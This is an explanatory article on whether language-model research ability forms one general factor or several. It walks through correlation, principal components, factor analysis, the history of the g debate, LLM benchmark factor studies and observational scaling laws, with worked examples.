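# Is machine learning research skill one ability or several? The evidence from AI model scores

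## The question and the statistics used to answer it

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Research in the field runs in a rough cycle of ideation, implementation and analysis. Ideation means proposing research ideas, such as a change to the way a model trains. Implementation means writing and running the code that tests those ideas, and analysis means interpreting the results. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can now attempt each of these steps. Researchers score them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking scheme.

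The question is whether a model that does well at implementation also does well at ideation and analysis. If so, one number per model would be nearly enough to describe its research skill. Otherwise, one model might code well but have poor ideas, while another has good ideas but misreads its own results. Psychologists have debated the same question about people for more than a century, and most of the statistics come from that debate.

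The scores can be arranged in a table, called the score matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each task or benchmark. The question is then whether the columns rank the models similarly.

### A small score matrix

Take five imaginary models with scores out of 100.

| Model | Ideation | Implementation | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 |
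| D | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| E | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The usual measure of agreement between two columns is the correlation, a number from -1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (perfect agreement). The calculation subtracts each column's average, here 40, from its scores, multiplies the two deviations in each row, and adds up the products. For ideation and implementation the products are 200, 0, 0, 100 and 400, which add up to 700. The last step divides this sum by the largest value it could have taken, which is 1,000 here because the squared deviations in each column add up to 1,000. The correlation is 0.7, and it is also 0.7 for the other two pairs of columns. A common variant, the rank correlation, uses only the order of the models, not the gaps between their scores. It gives the same answer here because the scores are evenly spaced. When every pair of columns correlates positively, psychologists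 call this a positive manifold.

Without models D and E, each pair of columns correlates at -0.5. The ranking of A, B and C changes from skill to skill, and the positive manifold comes entirely from D and E, which are better than the others at every skill. A correlation therefore depends on which models are in the table as well as on the skills, and a wide range of models, from weak to excellent, will tend to raise it.

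### Principal components

Three columns have only three correlations, which one can read directly, but thirty columns have 435, so analysts need a summary such as a principal component. This is a weighted sum of the columns, with the weights chosen so that the sum varies as much as possible between models. The squared weights must add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always make the sum vary more. Analysts normally first rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared deviation from the average. Three columns then have a total variance of 3.

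In the example, a weight of 0.58 on each column gives the component the largest possible variance, 2.4. This variance, called the component's eigenvalue, is 80% of the models' total variance of 3. Two further components, each a contrast between skills, account for the remaining 20%.

Because the weights are equal, the first component amounts to a model's total score, which is 90 for A, B and C, 150 for D and 180 for E. If each row is rebuilt from its total by replacing every score with the model's average, D and E are reproduced exactly. A, B and C all become 30, 30, 30, which loses the fact that C has the best ideas of the three and the worst code. A score matrix that a few components reproduce almost completely has low rank. This one is fairly close to rank one, but the single component leaves out the information that someone choosing between A, B and C would want.

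The 2.4 follows from the correlations. Add up p rescaled columns that all correlate with one another at r. The variance of the sum is p, one unit for each column, plus r for each of the p(p − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by p, which is what the equal weights do, gives 1 + (p − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, the first component therefore explains

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If three tests all correlate with each other at 0.6, the first principal component explains 2.2 / 3, or 73%, of the variance. It still explains 47% if the correlations are a weak 0.2, and 33% if the tests are uncorrelated, so the baseline for "variance explained" with three tests is a third rather than zero.

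Published figures are consistent with the formula. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) analysed four language-model benchmarks covering general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation was 0.90. The formula then gives the first component 92.5% of the variance, and Krakauer reports 92%. Among four later models, the average correlation was only 0.43, for which the formula gives 57% and Krakauer reports 64%. The second gap is larger because those correlations were unequal. In that case, applying the formula to the average gives only a minimum, since the best weights explain at least as much variance as equal ones. Both samples are tiny, and Krakauer treats such results as provisional. But the arithmetic holds for any sample, so a large first component and a high average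 correlation are the same finding.

If all the correlations between tasks are positive, every task must also have a positive weight on the first component, though papers often present this as a discovery. Suppose the best weights had mixed signs, plus on ideation and minus on implementation. Because the two columns rise together, that pair would subtract from the variance of the weighted sum. Making all the weights positive would make the pair add to the variance instead, so the mixed weights could not have been the best. A weight of exactly zero is also impossible, because in the best solution each column's weight is proportional to the weighted sum of its correlations with all the columns, and that sum is positive. An all-positive first component therefore provides no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves, and it does not show that the models have a general ability.

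A useful test is whether a second or third component is more than noise, because random numbers also produce components, and in a small table they produce large ones. With scores for only five models, the correlation between two unrelated columns varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and it reaches 0.7 in one direction or the other nearly one time in five. Parallel analysis accounts for this by generating many random tables of the same shape as the real one, finding the eigenvalues of each, and keeping only the real components whose eigenvalues are larger than their random counterparts.

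Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied the method to 4,395 models scored on 19 reasoning tasks. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, and the largest eigenvalue was 11.70, so one dimension was dominant. Parallel analysis still supported keeping five dimensions. A table of scores can have one very large dimension and several small but real ones, and whether the small ones matter depends on how the scores are used.

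### Factors and noise

Principal components summarise a table without any claim about what produced it. Factor analysis starts from such a claim. It treats the scores as the visible result of a few unobserved abilities, called factors, plus whatever is peculiar to each test. In the notation that Kearns uses,

x = Lf + e.

Here x is the list of one model's scores, f is the list of its hidden abilities, or factors, and e is what the factors leave unexplained, which is chance error plus anything that only one test measures. L is the table of loadings, which give how strongly each score depends on each factor. With a single factor, each test's score = loading × ability + noise, and the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings.

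In the five-model example, a loading of 0.84 on every test reproduces all the correlations, since 0.84 × 0.84 is 0.7. The factor then accounts for 70% of the variation and the leftover for 30%. The first principal component accounted for 80%. The extra ten points are noise, which the component includes because it has no separate term for error. Kearns describes principal component analysis as the factor model with e set to zero. If a quirk of phrasing in a benchmark lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can assign that effect to e, while principal component analysis mixes it into the supposed ability.

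Three tests are too few to test for a single factor. A one-factor model of three tests has three loadings to fit three correlations, so it nearly always fits perfectly. For example, the squared loading for ideation is its correlation with implementation times its correlation with analysis, divided by the correlation between implementation and analysis. The model fails only when the correlations are so uneven that a loading would have to exceed 1. With four or more tests the model can fail, because a single factor requires any two columns of the correlation table to keep a constant ratio. A study with one score each for ideation, implementation and analysis therefore can't show that a single factor fits better than several, however many AI models it includes. It needs several tasks for each skill.

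Having several tasks per skill also allows a more direct check. If ideation is a separate ability, two ideation benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than either does with an implementation benchmark. Measurement theorists call the strong correlation within a skill convergent validity and the weaker correlation across skills discriminant validity. Exploratory factor analysis looks for such clusters by estimating every task's loading on every factor, without specifying the clusters beforehand. Confirmatory factor analysis fixes some loadings at zero beforehand, for instance by letting an ideation factor affect only ideation tasks, and then measures how well the restricted model fits.

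### The argument about human intelligence

The English psychologist Charles Spearman began a dispute over what a positive manifold means, and these tools grew out of it. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, Spearman (1904) correlated pupils' standing in Classics, French, English and mathematics with their musical talent and their ability to tell two musical tones apart. All the correlations were positive, from 0.83 between Classics and French down to 0.40 between tone discrimination and musical talent. They also formed what he called a hierarchy, meaning that with the subjects in the right order, the correlations shrank steadily along every row and down every column of the table. A single factor with different loadings produces this pattern. After correcting for noise in the scores, Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate only because all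 of them draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". Later writers dropped "or group of Functions" and called the function g, for general intelligence.

Godfrey Thomson accepted the numbers but rejected the inference of a general factor. *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916) gives a counterexample using dice. Each test score is the total of several dice, and two tests can share some of them. The correlation between two tests is then the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their dice counts.

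Suppose there are ten independent elements of ability. Test A uses elements 1 to 7 and test B uses elements 4 to 10. Each test uses seven elements and the two tests share four, so their scores correlate at 4 / √(7 × 7) = 4/7, or about 0.57. This correlation comes entirely from the shared elements, with no general ability involved.

The first component can explain most of the variance even when no element enters every test, unlike in the two-test example, where the four shared elements could together be called the general ability. Suppose there are six independent elements, and ideation uses 1, 2, 3 and 4, implementation uses 3, 4, 5 and 6, and analysis uses 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each pair of tests shares two of its four elements and correlates at 0.5, so by the formula above the first component explains two thirds of the variance. In research, the elements might be skills like reading a paper accurately,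 writing working code or keeping track of a long experiment, with each stage using several of them.

Thomson tested this with a detailed simulation. He designed ten tests that drew on 145 elements, of which 109 belonged to one test each and none to more than five, so no element was common to all ten. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to simulate the scores of 36 boys. Spearman's numerical criterion should be close to 1 when a general factor exists, and Thomson's simulated scores gave 1.04. He calculated that an investigator would need more than a thousand subjects even to begin to distinguish his results from those produced by a true general factor. By comparison, Krakauer had complete scores on five benchmarks for 19 models. Thomson argued that correlations could not settle whether general ability exists, which he considered an open question. *A Gaggle of g's*, a later account of the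 dispute, describes it as rather one-sided, with most of the attacks coming from Thomson and his supporters.

The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone objected on different grounds, arguing that the number of factors had to be found in each study. He proved that the smallest number of independent factors that can exactly reproduce a table of correlations is the rank of that table, with the right values on its diagonal. In *The Vectors of Mind*, Thurstone (1934) re-analysed twenty tests that another researcher had used to support Spearman's single factor. He found that two factors were enough and that the tests formed a verbal cluster and a perceptual one.

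Thurstone's other points apply directly to tables of AI scores. He noted that several batteries of tests can each yield a single common factor, but a different one for each battery. If a few tests from each are pooled, one factor is no longer enough. The general factor of a battery made mostly of coding tasks will therefore lean towards coding, whatever it is called. He also pointed out that factor analysis determines how many factors are needed, but not which ones. Even data that one factor fits can be described with two or ten, just as a physicist may split one force into several.

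Thurstone also separated a test's reliability, the share of its variation that reflects real differences rather than chance, from its communality, the share it has in common with the other tests. The gap between the two is the share that reflects something only that test measures. In a study of sixty adjectives used to describe acquaintances, the gap was widest for "talented", at nearly 0.60, and Thurstone guessed that this was because no other word on the list referred to intellectual ability. Similarly, if a set of benchmarks had thirty for coding and only one for ideation, ideation could look like a peculiarity of one test only because there was no second test of it.

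A century after Spearman, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006) proposed in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* that test scores may correlate because abilities that start out separate help one another grow. They borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that benefit one another, and simulated 1,000 people with 16 mental abilities each. Each ability grew towards its own ceiling, and the ceilings were independent of one another. With no interaction between the abilities, the final scores barely correlated. When each ability slightly boosted the growth of every other, as a better memory helps a child learn better strategies, the final scores correlated at about 0.5. One dominant factor appeared and a one-factor model fitted well, although the simulation contained no general factor. When the boosts were stronger within groups of four abilities than between groups, the simulation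 produced four correlated factors, which is closer to the results of real intelligence tests.

This account, called mutualism, predicts that the general factor should strengthen as children grow, because their abilities reinforce one another during development. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this with data from about 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90 and found only a weak rise up to about age ten, much or all of which may have come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. It reports this as a failure to confirm the theory, though with important limitations. Van der Maas and colleagues list several objections to Thomson's sampling theory, including that brain damage sometimes destroys one narrow ability, whereas the theory predicts general impairment. These arguments against both theories rest on facts about human brains and don't affect the mathematical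 point that one general ability, overlapping small ones and mutually reinforcing ones can all generate nearly the same table.

### Three claims to keep apart

The statement "research skill is one ability" can mean at least three things, and people often treat evidence for one of them as evidence for another.

Research skill could be one ability in the sense that models rank alike on ideation, implementation and analysis. Correlations between the columns of a score matrix test this directly, but the answer depends on the models and tasks included. As the five-model table showed, rankings can agree across a wide range of models but not among models of similar strength, which are the ones people usually have to choose between. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so two columns can look more separate than they are.

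Another meaning is that a single cause produces all three skills. High correlations are compatible with this but don't establish it, for the reasons Thomson and the Amsterdam group gave. Writers on the subject distinguish psychometric g, a statistical index, from psychological g, a real capacity that explains the index. Language models add possible common causes that psychologists did not have to consider. One is size, which varies enormously between models, and larger models tend to do better at most things. When Kearns removed the part of each task score that model size predicted, the average correlation among his 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the agreement between tasks but left much of it unexplained. Krakauer notes that release date has a similar effect, because later models are better than early ones at nearly everything.

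People also say "one ability" when they mean that the three skills are equally hard, so that AI systems will master them at about the same time. Correlations don't measure this, because the calculation first subtracts each column's average. If every implementation score in the table were divided by four, the best model would get 15 out of 100, and no model could do much implementation. Yet every correlation would still be 0.7, and the first component would still explain 80% of the variance. Conversely, A, B and C average 30 on each of the three skills, so the skills are equally hard for them, but the three models' strengths differ about as much as three models' strengths can.

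## Factor analyses of language models that found three factors, or one

Two studies applied these tools to public scores of language models and reached different answers. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three abilities, while *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) found one. The models in both studies are long outdated, so the results don't describe current ones. The disagreement is still useful because much of it comes from choices that anyone studying research skill would also have to make.

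### Three factors from 29 models

Burnell and colleagues analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a public collection of benchmark results. The models date from 2020 to early 2023, and 17 of them came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which weighs how well a solution fits against how many factors it uses. This gave three factors. They then estimated the loadings, allowing the factors to correlate, and named each factor after the tasks that loaded on it most strongly.

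| Factor | Typical tasks | Correlation with model size (log scale) | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Answering questions about a passage, summarising news | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Core language modelling | Predicting the next piece of a text | 0.49 | -0.50 |
| Reasoning | School mathematics, pattern puzzles | 0.51 | 0.44 |

The three factors explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance. Larger models tended to be better at all three abilities. Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, was associated with better reasoning and worse language modelling, which makes sense because it moves a model away from plain text prediction. This suggests that separate factors can arise when developers train some models in a way that raises one group of scores and lowers another.

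The three-factor model fit poorly, scoring 0.70 on the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and analysts usually want at least 0.9. Burnell and colleagues attributed this to the small sample. They repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method, which works better with few language models, and again found three factors with nearly the same tasks in each.

A more serious worry is that the reasoning factor may be little more than a list of the things one model line did better than everything else at the time. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 had a reasoning factor score of 3.58 and text-davinci-002 scored 3.11, on a scale where the average model scores 0. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored between -0.60 and -0.01. Measured by squared scores, the two OpenAI models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning. Both are versions from the same model line, with 175 billion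 parameters each (parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets).

That would explain why TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and a test of spotting toxic comments both loaded on the same factor as school mathematics. Burnell and colleagues suggest instead that TruthfulQA requires a model to reason on the spot rather than rely on stored knowledge. The Bayesian check can't distinguish between these explanations because it uses the same 29 models.

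### One factor from 1,232 models

Ilić analyzed all 1,232 models then listed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. The tests correlated at 0.84 on average, and a single factor explained 85% of the variance. These two numbers measure nearly the same thing, as in the five-model example, where both were 0.7. The results were again 0.84 and 85% in a second dataset, which had 88 models' scores on the ten language-understanding tests of the GLUE benchmark.

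Parallel analysis of the leaderboard data supported two factors. Ilić rejected the second because it correlated at 0.8 with the first and was the main factor for only one test, TruthfulQA. But the battery had only one test of truthfulness. Thurstone had the same problem with "talented".

Ilić started with a narrow pool of 60 tests, 57 of them subject exams from one multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU. He kept only those on which at least 80% of the models scored 26% or more, since guessing gives about 25%. That left 22 tests, 19 of them from MMLU. The filter is sensible because guesses carry no information about ability, but it also removes the hardest subjects, where a separate ability might have shown up. As a check, Ilić randomly drew two separate sets of ten tests 100 times, and the general factors from the two sets correlated at 0.99 on average. This check is only partly reassuring, because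 nearly every test in either set was an MMLU exam.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac chose their tests more deliberately, picking 12 to represent four abilities from a standard model of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, domain knowledge, and reading and writing. Among 591 models, they again found a general factor and a smaller one that combined domain knowledge with reading and writing. General factor scores rose with the number of parameters, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the scores reflect intelligence or only achievement, as an exam result may mostly reflect what a student has studied.

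### How one table gives either answer

Suppose two coding tests correlate at 0.73, two writing tests also correlate at 0.73, and each coding test correlates with each writing test at 0.55. The following descriptions all fit these correlations.

| Description | Loadings of each coding test | Loadings of each writing test |
|---|---|---|
| A general factor and a small contrast between coding and writing | 0.80 and 0.30 | 0.80 and -0.30 |
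| Two uncorrelated skills | 0.78 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.78 |
| Two skills that correlate at 0.75 | 0.85 and 0 | 0 and 0.85 |

When factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two tests is the sum of the products of their loadings on each factor. The general-factor description gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.73 within a pair and 0.8 × 0.8 - 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.55 across pairs. The description with two uncorrelated skills gives the same correlations, apart from rounding. But in the general-factor description, one factor explains 64% of the variance and the other 9%, while in the two-skill description each factor explains about 36%.

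Analysts move between such descriptions by rotating the factors, and Thurstone pointed out that the data can't determine which description is right. An unrotated solution puts as much variance as possible into its first factor. Varimax, a common rotation, keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading towards zero or a large value. Ilić avoided varimax because this breaks up a general factor. Other rotations let the factors correlate, and any general ability then appears as the correlation between them.

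This accounts for part of the disagreement. Burnell and colleagues had 27 tasks with an average correlation of 0.56. By the earlier formula, the first component explains at least 58% of the variance. If they had reported only that component, readers would have seen a general factor, though a weaker one than Ilić found.

One can also look for a general factor above the three that Burnell and colleagues reported. Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43, while reasoning and language modelling correlated at only 0.22. The rule for three tests also applies to three factors, and it gives comprehension a squared loading of 0.51 × 0.43 / 0.22, which is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.26 for reasoning and 0.19 for language modelling. A general factor therefore reproduces the three correlations, but it is almost identical to comprehension and explains only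 about a quarter of the variation in reasoning.

That calculation is fragile because the 0.22 is estimated from only 29 models. Its 95% interval runs from -0.14 to 0.53, and a value slightly below 0.22 would require a loading above 1, which is impossible.

Rotation can't explain why the tasks correlated at 0.56 in one study and 0.84 in the other. The choice of tests probably explains much of the gap. MMLU was one of 27 tasks for Burnell and colleagues, but it supplied 19 of Ilić's 22 tests, and none of Ilić's tests measured next-word prediction. The type of correlation may matter too. Ilić used rank correlations, while Burnell and colleagues used ordinary ones, which give a lot of weight to the large lead of the two davinci models. The range of model sizes is a less likely explanation, since it was very wide in both studies.

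Ilić computed general scores by factor analysis and by principal components, and the two sets correlated at 0.99, so the choice of method made almost no difference to the large general factor. The choice matters much more for small factors.

### Eight skills, then one again

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, which they call skills, including everyday language understanding, reading long documents, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They used principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that sets aside whatever only one test measures. When they repeated the analysis with principal components, the two methods ranked the models differently on the matching dimensions, with correlations of only 0.49 to 0.73.

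The number eight depends on their stopping rules. They kept factors with eigenvalues above 1 and aimed to explain 85% of the variance. On Ilić's data, one factor would have met the 85% target. The eigenvalue rule is also lenient for a table of this shape, since random scores for 60 models on 44 tasks would produce more than a dozen such factors. They also defined the skills as uncorrelated, which rules out a general factor above them.

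Maimon and colleagues' checks do show that the eight-factor description is stable. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors came back with little change, and when they extracted only six or seven factors, some merged. But some of the factors are weak. The strongest loading on the one they label social and ethical judgment is 0.38, so that factor explains about 14% of the variance in the task it is most closely tied to. The factors also fit newer models less well. When they fitted the factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of 12 newer ones, the error was three to four times larger. Maimon and colleagues think the newer models have moved within the same structure, but errors that large could also mean that the structure has changed.

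More recently, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, again found a single factor. They also used principal axis factoring, on scores for 156 models on ten current benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Every benchmark loaded on it at 0.77 or more, with graduate-level science questions highest at 0.94. The general factor therefore still appears on much harder tests, including several that test coding or agent work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

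In the same paper, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern test from human intelligence research. Its scores were almost unrelated to the models' average on standard benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.09, so such a battery may miss some abilities. This is weak evidence, because with ten models chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.33 either way.

### Related models and missing tests

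Factor analysis assumes that the test-takers are independent, but language models are not. Many are modified copies of the same base model, and even unrelated developers use similar designs and train on much of the same internet text. To reduce this dependence, Ilić and Gignac used a clustering method to remove near-copies from a set of 3,862 models. After they also dropped models that had disappeared from the site, 2,415 remained. They then removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, which left 591.

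The results were much the same with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so near-copies did not create the general factor, though they did make it look more certain than it was. Comparing names doesn't show when two differently named models were built from the same base model, so even the 591 models probably amount to far fewer independent cases.

Maimon and colleagues tested 60 models from 24 families. Correlations between unrelated tasks vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.13 if there are 60 independent models, but 0.21 if there are only 24. Families can also produce factors. If one developer's base model was trained on an unusually large amount of code, every model built on it will be good at coding, and the analysis may report a coding factor that is just a difference between two companies. The two davinci models may have had this effect on the reasoning factor in 2023.

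A battery must also include tasks that test the abilities in question. Burnell and colleagues say that the results of any factor analysis depend on its tasks, and they suggest that finding abilities beyond their three may require new kinds of task. For research skill, the limited range of tasks is the more serious limitation. The 2023 and 2024 studies used exam questions, reading, summarising, mathematics and text prediction, and Maimon and colleagues used similar kinds of task to define their eight skills. None of these studies asked a model to propose a research idea or interpret an experiment, so none could have found a separate factor for ideation or analysis.

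The 2026 battery comes closest, because it includes SciCode, a research coding benchmark built by scientists. SciCode's loading of 0.92 means that the general factor accounts for 85% of its variation between models, leaving at most 15% for noise and anything specific to research coding. Among these 156 models, then, skill at writing scientific code was closely correlated with general ability. However, SciCode covers only part of implementation, and it could not have formed a research factor of its own because it was the only research benchmark among the ten.

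## Observational scaling laws: a few components that predict other tasks

Factor analysis describes the tasks already in a score matrix. A harder test is whether a few dimensions can predict scores on a task outside it. If a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks predicted how well it proposes ideas or interprets experiments, testing those skills separately would add little. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) develops a method for making such predictions, but applies it to general tasks, not research.

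A scaling law is a curve that predicts a model's performance from the resources used to train it, usually compute, the number of arithmetic operations. Developers normally fit one by training the same kind of model at several sizes, which is expensive, and the curve holds only for that family of models. Ruan and colleagues instead fit curves to many existing models from different families. Because some families gain much more ability than others from the same amount of compute, the researchers replaced compute with principal components of the models' benchmark scores. They call these curves observational because fitting them requires no new training.

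### How the method works

The score matrix covered 77 base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from 21 families. The eight benchmarks tested general knowledge (MMLU), common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and several languages (XWinograd).

The first step is to extract three principal components:

S = γB

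B is the list of one model's scores, γ contains the weights, and S contains the model's three component scores. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the three together explained about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret the first as general capability because it is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, the second as reasoning because it emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third as programming.

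The second step is to fit a curve from the components to accuracy on a new task, Y:

Y = (1 − h) + h × σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The β values determine how much each component matters for the task, and α reflects how hard the task is. The number h allows for guessing by setting the lowest possible score at 1 − h. Ruan and colleagues kept h between 0.8 and 1, and in most experiments the best fit was exactly 1, which makes no allowance for guessing. They adjusted scores for chance before fitting only on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

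A third equation connects the components to compute. Within a family f,

S = θ log C + ν

where C is training compute, and θ and ν are constants for that family. For the first component, this straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family. The constants differ between families, but the curve for Y is the same for all of them. The method therefore assumes that the way developers train a model affects how much ability it gains from its compute, and that any two models with the same component scores will do equally well on a new task. If ideation depends on something the components miss, this assumption fails.

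### One prediction, worked through

Because the components are weighted sums of benchmark scores, the expression inside σ reduces to a sum with one weight per benchmark. Ruan and colleagues published these weights for GSM8K with chain-of-thought prompting, in which worked examples encourage the model to write out its reasoning before answering. They left GSM8K out of the inputs because they were predicting its score. For Llama-2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, the sum is as follows.

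| Benchmark | Score | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.698 | 5.03 | 3.51 |
| ARC-C | 0.673 | 2.04 | 1.37 |
| HellaSwag | 0.873 | -0.10 | -0.09 |
| Winogrande | 0.837 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.449 | 1.75 | 0.79 |
| XWinograd | 0.825 | -2.39 | -1.97 |
| HumanEval | 0.299 | 2.58 | 0.77 |
| Constant | | | -4.77 |
| Total | | | 0.42 |

The predicted accuracy with chain of thought is σ(0.42), or 60%. The weights for ordinary prompting give only 17%. For Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in the same family, the predictions are 16% with chain of thought and 6% with ordinary prompting. The predicted gain from chain of thought is 10 points for the small model and 43 for the large one.

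Training compute is a poor guide to scores across model families. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, used 4.6 times as much training compute as Llama-2-7B, yet the formula predicts a score of only 9% for BLOOM and 16% for Llama-2-7B. A curve based on compute or size alone would have put BLOOM ahead. Ruan and colleagues also convert such predictions into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need for the same score, which for BLOOM is about a tenth of the compute it used.

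### Predicting strong models from weak ones

For the main tests, Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2-7B, then used them to predict the performance of the other 30. Llama-2-70B was trained with ten times as much compute as Llama-2-7B.

Ruan and colleagues began with tasks that other researchers had called emergent, meaning that small models score near chance and larger ones improve suddenly, in a way that the small models' scores don't predict. These included unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. The arithmetic tasks were too easy to predict because many of the weaker models already did well on them. For those tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of its earlier value and removed GSM8K from the inputs.

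With scores from many models, the apparent jumps became smooth S-shaped curves. The three components predicted the stronger models' scores more accurately than training compute or parameter count did. This held for most choices of which models to hold out, with much lower overall error in seven of eight set-ups with emergent tasks. The components were worse at predicting transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the abilities this task needs. The benchmarks could also miss abilities that research needs.

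They also published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The predictions were reasonable and again beat predictions based on compute, although those for GSM8K with ordinary prompting were somewhat off. This is stronger evidence than the original tests, because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit models that did not yet exist.

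The components also predicted how well stronger models would do with chain-of-thought prompting and with self-consistency, which samples several chains of reasoning (five in this case) and combines their answers. Training compute and parameter count were less reliable predictors, but on BIG-Bench Hard, compute alone also gave reasonable predictions, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes much of the noise.

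The evidence on agent tasks is thinner. Ruan and colleagues used two collections of these tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and extracted new components from the scores of instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. They fitted curves to the weaker models and accurately predicted the top 10%, but that group contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. When they held out 20% of the models on AgentBench, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest ones. They could not compare these predictions with predictions from compute, because the developers of the proprietary models had not disclosed how much they used. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had the largest weight in the fitted formulas for both collections, so programming scores were especially useful for predicting agent performance.

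Ruan and colleagues also tested one to four components. Three gave the most reliable predictions overall, and two or three worked best on agent tasks. If a single general ability explained everything, one component would have done as well as three. The second and third components therefore help predict other tasks, even though together they explain only about 17% of the variance.

### What low rank leaves open

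The 97% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. With eight benchmarks, the three largest components always explain at least 37.5% of the variance. The models also varied widely in strength, from one with 70 million parameters to several with more than 70 billion, and their training compute varied by a factor of almost 50,000. As in the five-model example, such a wide range makes scores on different tests correlate.

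Ruan and colleagues also centred each column without rescaling it, so benchmarks with a wider spread of scores counted for more. HellaSwag scores ran from about 0.27 to 0.89, but TruthfulQA scores only from about 0.32 to 0.60. The components could therefore miss a separate dimension of truthfulness with little effect on the 97% figure. TruthfulQA was also the only test that formed its own factor in Ilić's data.

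Even when a few components predict scores on every task, models can rank differently from task to task, because each task has its own weights (β) on those components. CodeLlama-34B, for example, is a Llama model with extra training on code. On GSM8K with chain of thought, the published weights predict 60% for Llama-2-70B and 44% for CodeLlama-34B. On BIG-Bench Hard with chain of thought, they predict 42% for Llama-2-70B and 52% for CodeLlama-34B, on the chance-adjusted scale. The order reverses because the BIG-Bench Hard formula gives programming much more weight. Likewise, the same three components could predict both ideation and implementation even if different models did best at each.

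The components also need not be abilities. In the GSM8K formula, a higher score on XWinograd lowers the prediction, although it is hard to see how understanding more languages could make a model worse at arithmetic. For three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has the largest weight, nearly 16 times that of MMLU. These weights make sense as corrections in a formula whose inputs all rise together, but not as a list of the abilities that subtraction needs. Ruan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a method that allows only positive weights and got a different set of components, which were also interpretable and some of which correlated with one another. As with rotated factors, we can't tell from the scores which set is right.

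*What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images as well as text. Three components explained over 95% of the variance in text benchmark scores, and curves fitted to those components predicted accuracy on image tasks. But the curves were fitted on just two model families, and three components would probably capture most of the variation among so few families anyway.

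Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for contamination, where test questions leak into the training data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that training on the test or target tasks can make later performance look more predictable than it is. Some of the agreement between benchmarks could therefore come from developers preparing for the same well-known tests. Predictions could be worse for an unpublished research task, since few developers would have prepared for it.

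### Does the first component measure ability or size?

Kearns argued that both factor analysis and observational scaling laws confuse a model's size with its ability. In his data from BIG-Bench Hard, the largest factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared, and parameter count accounted for 47% of the variation in that factor. He proposed a structured capabilities model that keeps the factor equation x = Lf + e but adds an equation for the abilities:

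f = w log n + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w determines how much each ability rises with size, and u is the part of ability that size does not explain. He also transformed the scores to correct for guessing and to straighten the S-shaped curve, so that a linear model could fit them.

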